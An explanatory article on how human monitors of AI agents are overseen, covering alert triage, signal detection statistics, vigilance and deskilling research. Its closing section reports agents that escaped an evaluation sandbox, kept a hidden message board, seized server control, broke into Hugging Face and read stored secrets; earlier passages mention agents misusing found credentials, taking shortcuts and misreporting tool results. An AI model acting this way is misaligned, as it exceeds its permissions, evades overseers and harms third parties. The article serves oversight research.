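# Overseeing the human monitors of AI agents, and keeping that oversight working

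## Who watches AI agents, and why do the watchers need watching?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps towards it and carries them out by using other programs to run code, edit files, send messages and move data. Because agents take actions rather than only answer questions, companies that use them have people, called human monitors, review what the agents have done and step in when something goes wrong. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that scans agent activity and raises alerts. Meta-monitoring means checking whether the monitors, human or automated, still detect and act on what they should.

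Human monitors see very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity inside the leading AI developers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. Because people read so few, each reading matters a lot, and if a handful of readers became careless, the company might lose most of its human oversight without any visible change.

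### From an agent's action to a stop

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent finds an employee's access key in a configuration file and uses it to log in to a server unrelated to the test. Whether anyone stops it depends on logging, alerts, triage, escalation and intervention. Each of these steps involves human judgement, even those that look automatic.

The company first needs a log, a stored record of what the agent read, wrote and did, usually called a transcript or trajectory. Someone must decide in advance which agents to log and in how much detail. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents take on new clients. Storing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to be practical, and the data are held by several firms that do not share them. Srikumar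 and Nguyen recommend logging selectively and monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest. That seems right, but coverage then depends on someone's estimate of risk, and a bad estimate won't show up in the log because the activity nobody thought worth recording is missing. Large developers have gaps too. Anthropic's coverage figure applies to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claims to monitor most, but not all, of its deployment settings.

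If the log exists, an automated monitor reads it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes OpenAI's system, which reviews sessions after they end. It checks the agent's tool use and internal reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and it sends suspicious cases to people. Because this monitoring is offline, the agent has already used the key by the time the monitor reads the transcript. People choose what counts as suspicious and how flags are filtered before anyone reads them. At Anthropic, further automated filtering and AI-written summaries reduce the 100,000 weekly flags to the 50 that someone opens. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes a more formal filter, adapted from aerospace and medical engineering, which scores each failure by severity, probability and exposure and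 calls in a person at two designated levels of severity. If the people who set up the scoring underrate the misuse of access keys, nobody will see our agent's login.

When a monitoring system raises an alert, a reviewer has to close it, investigate it or pass it to someone with more authority. The reviewer may mistake a login with a valid key for routine work and close the alert. Unless somebody reopens the case, the only trace of the mistake is one closed alert among many. To avoid this, reviewers need to know more than the tool. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a system flags a possible compliance breach at a bank, the reviewer needs knowledge of banking to decide whether the agent made a defensible call or a discriminatory one.

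A reviewer who recognises the problem must escalate it to people who can pause or stop the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to name in advance the person or role that owns each consequential decision, since without an owner nobody is responsible for resolving an escalation. A reviewer can also pick the wrong recipient or describe an urgent case as minor, and the escalation will still count as done.

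The last step is stopping the agent. OpenAI has disclosed one incident with timings, which Pistillo and colleagues use to illustrate the delays. The automated monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Nearly all the delay therefore came after a person had opened the case, which would have been hidden if OpenAI had said only that it detected and stopped the run. The timings alone do not show whether the response was too slow, since an unclear case may need hours of investigation.

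### Users, reviewers and responders

People in quite different positions do the work called human oversight. The most familiar is the user who approves the steps of their own agent. Until April 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could choose between a mode that frequently asked for their approval and one that gave the agent full access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a further option in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which the agent works). Users have the advantage of context, because they set the task and can often tell whether, for example, a login to some server makes sense.

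A dedicated reviewer of alerts has much less of that context, because the alerts come from many agents working for many colleagues, the reviewer did not set any of the tasks, and the work may be days old. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. An on-call responder has much less time. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that staff who are notified must either dismiss the flag quickly as a false positive or pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes. One company can have all of these arrangements at once. In a risk report, Anthropic lists informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use, automatic offline monitoring, monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and security monitoring.

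Most studies of people overseeing agents are about users, but reviewers and responders do most of the monitoring inside AI laboratories. A finding that users approve too readily is therefore only indirect evidence about reviewers, who work through a queue of strangers' transcripts. Reviewers have no deadlines of their own that depend on the agent's work, but they also know far less about what the work was for.

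### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Monitors make two kinds of errors, and a table of counts shows each kind separately. In this invented example, a reviewer has judged 1,000 alerts, of which 20 were real problems.

| | Reviewer flags as a problem | Reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of real problems reviewed by the monitor that the monitor detects, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. The miss rate is the remaining 25 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags as problems, here 98 out of 980, or 10 per cent. The base rate is the share of all reviewed cases that are real problems, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2 per cent.

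Because harmful cases are rare, 98 of the 113 cases this reviewer flags, or 87 per cent, are harmless, even though the reviewer is right about nine harmless cases in ten. At a large developer, even tiny flag rates produce long queues. Anthropic's automated monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, and that is enough to produce the 100,000 flags a week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore says that a company must convert its percentages into an expected number of cases for human review before it calls them a policy.

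It also matters which stages of monitoring a company's reported catch rate covers. Companies test their automated monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to include harmful actions a misbehaving agent might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the later filters pass them on to a human reviewer. Suppose that the monitor flags 90 out of 100 attacks, the filters pass on 60 of those, and the reviewers escalate 45. The company could truthfully report a 90 per cent catch rate for its monitor, even though the whole process catches only 45 per cent of the attacks.

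### Why few problems found is not good news by itself

In practice, nobody has the whole table. The company knows that its reviewer flagged 113 cases and cleared 887, and after investigating the 113 it learns that 15 were real problems. It doesn't learn that the reviewer missed 5 more among the 887, because nobody looks at a cleared case again. Without that number, the company can't calculate the catch rate. It hears about false alarms quickly, because colleagues complain when they spend an afternoon investigating one. So in ordinary work, a monitor gets plenty of correction for flagging too much and almost none for flagging too little.

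The difficulty is easy to state as a formula. If a monitor reviews N cases, with base rate b and catch rate c, then

expected number of problems found = N × b × c.

The record contains the number of cases, N, and the number of problems found, from which one can estimate only the product of the problem rate, b, and the catch rate, c. A record of two problems in 1,000 cases could come from a monitor who catches 95 per cent of problems if the agents had caused two, or from one who catches 10 per cent if they had caused twenty. A record of no problems is also ambiguous. If the queue held ten real problems and the monitor had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each, the chance of finding none would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

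Meta-monitoring is needed because a poor monitor and a well-behaved agent leave the same record, and reading that record more closely will not separate them. When OpenAI described its monitoring of coding agents in March 2026, it had not yet detected a real case of sabotage or scheming. There may well have been none, but a monitor unable to recognise such a case would also have detected none. OpenAI did report that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI replies that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases. That seems correct, because the monitor and the employees could agree on those cases and both miss any number of others.

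A similar failure occurred in Anthropic's chat traffic, where no agents were involved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological content, so flagged traffic was neither recorded nor sent to a reviewer. Anthropic later ran one of its models over everything people had typed in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. A flag is not a confirmed harm, and the cause was a configuration fault rather than a tired reviewer. Still, the earlier lack of reports was not evidence that the traffic was safe, and only checking the traffic again could show that. Human monitors can be checked in a similar way, by giving them cases whose answer someone already knows or by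 having another person review what they have cleared.

### Seeing, judging and acting in time

To check monitors, we need to know what they should be able to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper describes a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the result. This loop runs in three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs; in the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many tasks; and in the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts.

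Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a reasonable goal, but as a measurement it has the same problem as N × b × c, since harm may be rare because oversight works or because the system has so far produced little for it to catch. Their preconditions for success are more useful to anyone designing a check. To monitor well, the overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, and a workable action must exist. These conditions reduce to whether monitors see the problem, judge it correctly and act in time. Separating these matters because the remedies differ; for example, more training won't help a reviewer whose screen never showed the login.

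Even a complete log may not let a human monitor see what AI agents did. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, cites an experiment in which five cooperating agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking how they reached the answer would have to read a log of 7,230 words.

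Passi and Singh give an example of a failure of judgement from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off by averaging each fly's values and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they went through its procedure. The information had been available throughout, but they had first judged the result without questioning the method. A check only on whether they had opened the file would have missed this failure.

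Whether overseers act in time depends on their authority and on how many of them there are. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention, but that builders tend to supply the means of intervening and neglect the knowledge and observation. A pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or escalate a concern, and to give those people time for the work. Otherwise the overseer becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person placed to take the blame for a failure they had no real power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they applied their framework to hiring, where having two designated overseers created a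 risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

Even with a clear line of authority, reviewers can receive more flags than they can read. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years, though they grant that a company could speed up in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies set a maximum load for each reviewer and, once the queue exceeds it, slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

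Outside evaluators have so far focused on automated monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which examined the coverage and accuracy of monitors from inside a developer. The paper leaves for future assessments the questions of whether the monitors' flags reach the right reviewers and whether those reviewers act soon enough to prevent harm. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and several of his co-authors work, has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

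## How does a human monitor get worse over time?

A human monitor can become less reliable within half an hour or over several months, and the fast and slow declines have different causes. Psychologists have studied such declines since the 1940s in people who watch radar screens, search X-ray images or supervise automatic machinery. Very little of this research involves AI agents, so applying it to someone who reads agent transcripts is an inference, which is safer for some causes than for others.

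### Attention within a shift

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German U-boats. *Workload Transition*, a volume from the National Academies Press, reports that these observers were well trained and motivated, yet missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built the clock test, in which a person watches a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reports the occasional double step. His observers detected fewer double steps as a two-hour watch went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Much of the decline came within the first half-hour.

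The clock test is an extreme case because the signal is brief, the observer can't look at it again, and nothing else happens between signals. A reviewer of stored transcripts sets their own pace and can reread a suspicious passage, so the decline is probably milder for them than for a user who watches an agent work in real time. The decline is also temporary, since a rested observer starts the next watch afresh. A company that tested its monitors only in the first half-hour of a shift would miss it.

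### Rare problems

Monitors also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

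This decline can occur without fatigue, even within a single experimental session, as people learn how rarely a target appears. A company could therefore cause it just by moving a new reviewer from training to live work. If half the training transcripts contained an attack but only one in fifty live transcripts does, the reviewer's catch rate may drop in the first days on the job.

A monitor who misses more problems may no longer recognise them, or may still suspect them but not act. Telling these two causes apart requires measuring false alarms as well as misses.

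### Sensitivity and response threshold

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. It assumes that the monitor feels some degree of suspicion about each case and flags every case above a certain cut-off. Real problems tend to arouse more suspicion than harmless cases, but the two distributions of suspicion overlap. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, so it measures how well the monitor tells problems from harmless cases. The response threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is positive when the monitor leans towards clearing cases and negative when they lean towards flagging them.

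Both can be calculated from the catch rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 per cent gives 0, 90 per cent gives 1.282 and 10 per cent gives −1.282.

Suppose a monitor starts out catching 90 per cent of problems with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. Then d' is 1.282 + 1.282, or 2.56, and c is 0. Some months later the monitor catches 70 per cent, and the false alarm rate has fallen to 3 per cent. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.03) is −1.881, d' is now 2.41 and c is 0.68. Sensitivity has barely changed, so the monitor can still see the problems, but the threshold has risen a lot, which means the monitor has become reluctant to flag them.

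Other monitors could arrive at the same catch rate of 70 per cent by different routes, as these invented figures show.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Has become reluctant to flag | 70% | 3% | 2.41 | 0.68 |
| Has lost skill | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Clears two cases in nine without reading them | 70% | 7.8% | 1.94 | 0.45 |

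A monitor who is reluctant to flag cases needs a reason to flag the ones they are unsure about. Teaching them what an attack looks like would achieve little, because they already know. A monitor who has lost skill needs practice or training, and telling them to flag more would only produce more false alarms. A monitor who clears cases without reading them may have too many to review.

A monitor's growing reluctance to flag problems is hard to notice because it looks like improvement by most ordinary measures. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 20 real problems, the monitor might at first miss 2 problems and raise 98 false alarms, which makes 900 verdicts correct. After the monitor's threshold for flagging rises, the monitor might miss 6 problems and raise about 29 false alarms, which makes about 965 verdicts correct. The share of flags that are real doubles from 16 to 32 per cent. A manager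 who looked only at accuracy, or at complaints about wasted investigations, would see an improvement, even though the monitor now misses three times as many problems.

The shift isn't irrational either. If a monitor wanted only to make as few errors as possible, the best threshold would be

c = ln[(1 − b) / b] / d'

where b is the base rate. With a base rate of 2 per cent and a d' of 2.56, this comes to 1.52, and a monitor with that threshold would catch only about 41 per cent of problems. The formula counts a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 49 times as costly, the best threshold would be 0 again. People who learn from experience that nearly every alert is harmless may thus be adjusting sensibly to the frequency of problems while giving too little weight to what a missed one would cost.

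There is strong evidence, at least for searching images, that rarity affects the threshold more than sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 1 to 30 per cent of cases to one where they appeared in 40 to 60 per cent. The threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. In most of the experiments, rare targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, and a reviewer of agent activity may face a far lower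 rate.

People who got feedback after every case on whether they were right raised their thresholds further than people who got none. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to the fact that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing there. When people classify items one at a time, which is closer to judging alerts, withholding feedback can reverse the shift, so that people broaden their idea of a category as it becomes rare and flag more items.

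Monitors of AI agents fall between these two. They hear about many of their false alarms and almost none of their misses. In two of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers exaggerated the number of misses in the feedback they gave participants, who then became more willing to report a target. Feedback made up mainly of false alarms should make monitors less willing to flag a problem, though this is an inference from image searches and not a measurement of transcript reviewers.

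If the problem is a high threshold, a remedy that works should also produce more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. It also raised false alarms, which is consistent with a high threshold.

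*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. The study measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches in which 10 or 50 per cent of cases had a target, and it attributes most missed rare targets to these lapses. If monitors clear cases while their minds wander, their results would resemble the last row of the table, with a higher threshold but also a clear loss of measured sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues found no such loss on average, which is evidence against lapses being the full explanation. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because asking people to flag more readily won't help with cases they never took in.

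### Trust in a system that usually works

People who supervise automation also have reason to look less carefully because the automation is usually right. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simple flight simulator. Over four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the missed faults. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency.

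However, when watching for engine faults was the only task, people detected the system's failures efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. So complacency seems to depend on having other tasks. Busy people shift their attention away from the part of the job that appears to need them least. This describes users of coding agents well, since they approve the agent's steps between other pieces of work. It describes dedicated reviewers less well, although a long queue also competes for their attention, because time spent on one transcript leaves less for the next.

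The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, puts professional pilots' error rate at about 55 per cent in simulator scenarios where they could have checked the automation against other information. It names no study for this, so the number deserves little weight. Its example of a radiologist is more useful. After a hundred scans with an accurate AI, the radiologist drifts from evaluating the image to confirming what the machine has marked. Anyone who reviews agents through AI-written summaries could drift in the same way. Once the summaries have been right many times, checking them against the full transcripts seems like wasted effort, and if the reviewer stops checking, their verdict adds nothing to the summary.

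### Repeated alerts

Hospitals have long worried about alert fatigue, the tendency of doctors to dismiss on-screen warnings. The term covers two processes. One is overload, in which people receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. This can begin on the first day. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect over weeks or months as people get used to it.

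In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for both in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

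The results support the overload explanation. For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, they were 30 per cent less likely to accept one. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for every additional five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same alert for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. These results come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, so they do not prove that sending someone more alerts would make that person ignore more of them.

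It remains unclear whether people become desensitised to one particular alert over months. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no general decline in acceptance. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But they also cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks. There is better evidence that frequent and repetitive alerts go with fewer responses.

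The study measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, not how often they judged them correctly. Many of the dismissed warnings were surely pointless, but with more than a million alerts nobody could check which. The study therefore gives neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate, and can't show whether the clinicians' sensitivity or their threshold had changed. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88 per cent of its repeats, against 52 per cent if they had accepted it the first time. Some of this difference must reflect stable facts about the patient, but where the first judgement was wrong, habit would tend to preserve the mistake. The problem of repeats carries over to AI agents. If a coding agent sets off the same alert every day through the same harmless action, its reviewer will reasonably learn to close that alert quickly, and may do so on the day the cause is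 different.

### Loss of skill through disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more of a job a machine does, the less its human operators practise the job and the less they know about the state of the process. Yet they must take over when the machine fails, which is when the work is hardest. The obvious parallel for AI agents is a programmer who used to write code and now reviews what an agent has written. Unlike reluctance to flag, a loss of skill should show up as a fall in sensitivity.

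The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

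Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. If the AI caused the drop, doctors with decades of experience became noticeably worse at finding adenomas within a few months.

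That "if" matters because the detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how many of those patients the doctors catch. If 40 per cent of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' catch rate would have fallen from 71 to 56 per cent. But the detection rates would be the same if the catch rate had stayed at 71 per cent and the share of patients with adenomas had fallen to about 32 per cent. The patients did change between the two periods, and adjusting for age and sex may not remove every difference. Zhou raises this objection in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, and adds that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani,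 a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, although these are too uncommon for a precise comparison.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the clinics removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of them did better at the end than at the start and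 three did worse. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. The gain that remained at the end almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Three doctors with below-average rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure.

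The trials' results could both be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still relying on it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That is plausible, but other differences could also explain the results, such as the measure, the AI product and the longer period over which the Norwegian doctors kept gaining experience. The Norwegian trial was also small enough to miss a modest decline. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds after AI, relative to before, ran from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher.

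If the loss is real but temporary, that would only partly reassure a company whose reviewers work with an automated monitor every day. Those reviewers are in a situation closer to the Polish one, except that they may never work a day without the AI. Nobody would see how well they find problems on their own until the automated monitor missed one.

Doctors' eye movements suggest one way this might happen. Both Zhou and Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes a shorter distance when an AI marked growths on the screen. If they keep that habit without the AI, they will search less of the image even though they know as much about adenomas as before. A decline in skill may therefore be partly a change in how doctors search the image, which might be quicker to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

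### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this older research to AI agents and concludes, "Oversight degrades the overseer." It is a position paper based on existing studies and reports no new experiment.

Overseers of an agent have to follow its plan, know what it has done so far, judge each proposed action as an expert would and foresee the consequences. Agents produce material faster than people can read it, and much of the overseers' work is approving one routine step after another. Under this load, they fall back on quick rules of thumb. The agent also does the work that would have maintained their expertise. As agents improve, they need correction less often, so overseers get less practice and find it harder to stay engaged. The remaining failures are rare and unfamiliar, the kind overseers are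 now least prepared to handle.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, and a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval even more likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, if they measure approval when the real goal is a correct action that someone has properly checked. The loop is a hypothesis, and the paper cites no case where anyone has observed all of it.

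Some of the evidence does concern agents. In one study that the paper cites, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also grew distant from the code they were supposed to review. Other developers have publicly described approving an agent's steps as stultifying. These reports show that people take shortcuts and get bored, but not that the same people caught more errors earlier, which we would need to know to conclude that monitors get worse over time.

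Much of the remaining evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as students who write essays with a chatbot. The paper's stated focus is people who both use and oversee AI, and for them the distinction between the two roles may not matter much. It matters for a dedicated reviewer in an AI laboratory, who may spend all day judging transcripts without handing their own work to an agent, and could even get better at recognising misconduct through practice. Falling vigilance and the effect of rare targets would still apply to this reviewer, but loss of skill through delegation might not. The evidence therefore supports "using agents degrades the overseer" better than it supports the paper's own slogan.

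The paper considers the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, redesigning oversight around today's findings would address a temporary problem. Mitchell and colleagues first reply that the comparison fails because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise partway through a multi-step plan. This difference is real, but it shows only that overseeing an agent is harder, and people might still learn to do it.

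Their second reply is that reports of mental decline and wandering attention are already accumulating, and that these reports are consistent with a study in which brain recordings showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is the weakest part of the answer, because self-reports can't establish how many errors someone misses and the study tested essay writing rather than oversight.

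The third reply is that adaptation takes time, and agents change faster than their users or the scientists who study them can follow. Improving an agent can also make it harder to oversee. The paper cites a finding that training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had done. People who had learned to recognise one model's mistakes would have to learn again for its successor.

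Research on rare targets answers the objection better. It shows that people adapt quickly to how often they find something. A monitor whose agent behaves well for months learns to expect no problems and raises their threshold for reporting one. More experience of the same kind would strengthen that expectation. For adaptation to improve oversight, monitors would need to learn about the problems they missed, which they seldom do in ordinary work. One of the many remedies the paper lists would give them this feedback, by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the monitor catches them.

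## What has happened when nobody checked the monitors?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The staff who handled OpenAI's alerts found the problem but let it continue. In March 2018, an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's operator wasn't looking. Both companies relied on people to watch an automated system and step in when it went wrong. Uber rarely checked how well its people did this, and OpenAI has described no such check on the staff who handled its alerts.

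### OpenAI's warnings before the break-in

Many of OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But during earlier training runs, agents had begun to misuse an internal server that supplied them with software packages, reaching the internet through it and leaving notes for each other on it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026.

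| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
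| July 5 | After agents had overloaded the server, an alert led responders to signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Nothing that OpenAI has reported, while agents broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 19 | A tool raised an alert about unusual account activity connected to the server | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

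So detection worked three times before the break-in. The staff on call on June 27 investigated the alert and traced it to the right source, so they weren't careless in any ordinary sense. They knew agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them and using the server to move through the network, but they still advised letting the run continue.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One possible explanation, though only an inference, is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack could look like the evaluation working as intended. Once the responders knew the activity came from the evaluation, they may have thought that explained it. But knowing that an evaluation caused an alert doesn't establish that the evaluation permitted the behaviour.

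The information also did not reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders had seen it on June 27. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post to the report, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They treated the incident as a server security fault. They blocked the route agents had used to gain control, removed the exposed credentials and told the server's developer about the flaw. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect.

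This repaired the server promptly and competently but did not change the agents' behaviour. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet, and they set up a new message board later on July 8. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

Detection failed during the break-in itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on July 20, while investigating the July 19 alert. After that alert, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

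### How much blame does the record support?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's statement, because an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. The response to the July 5 alert came six days before the break-in and did not prevent it.

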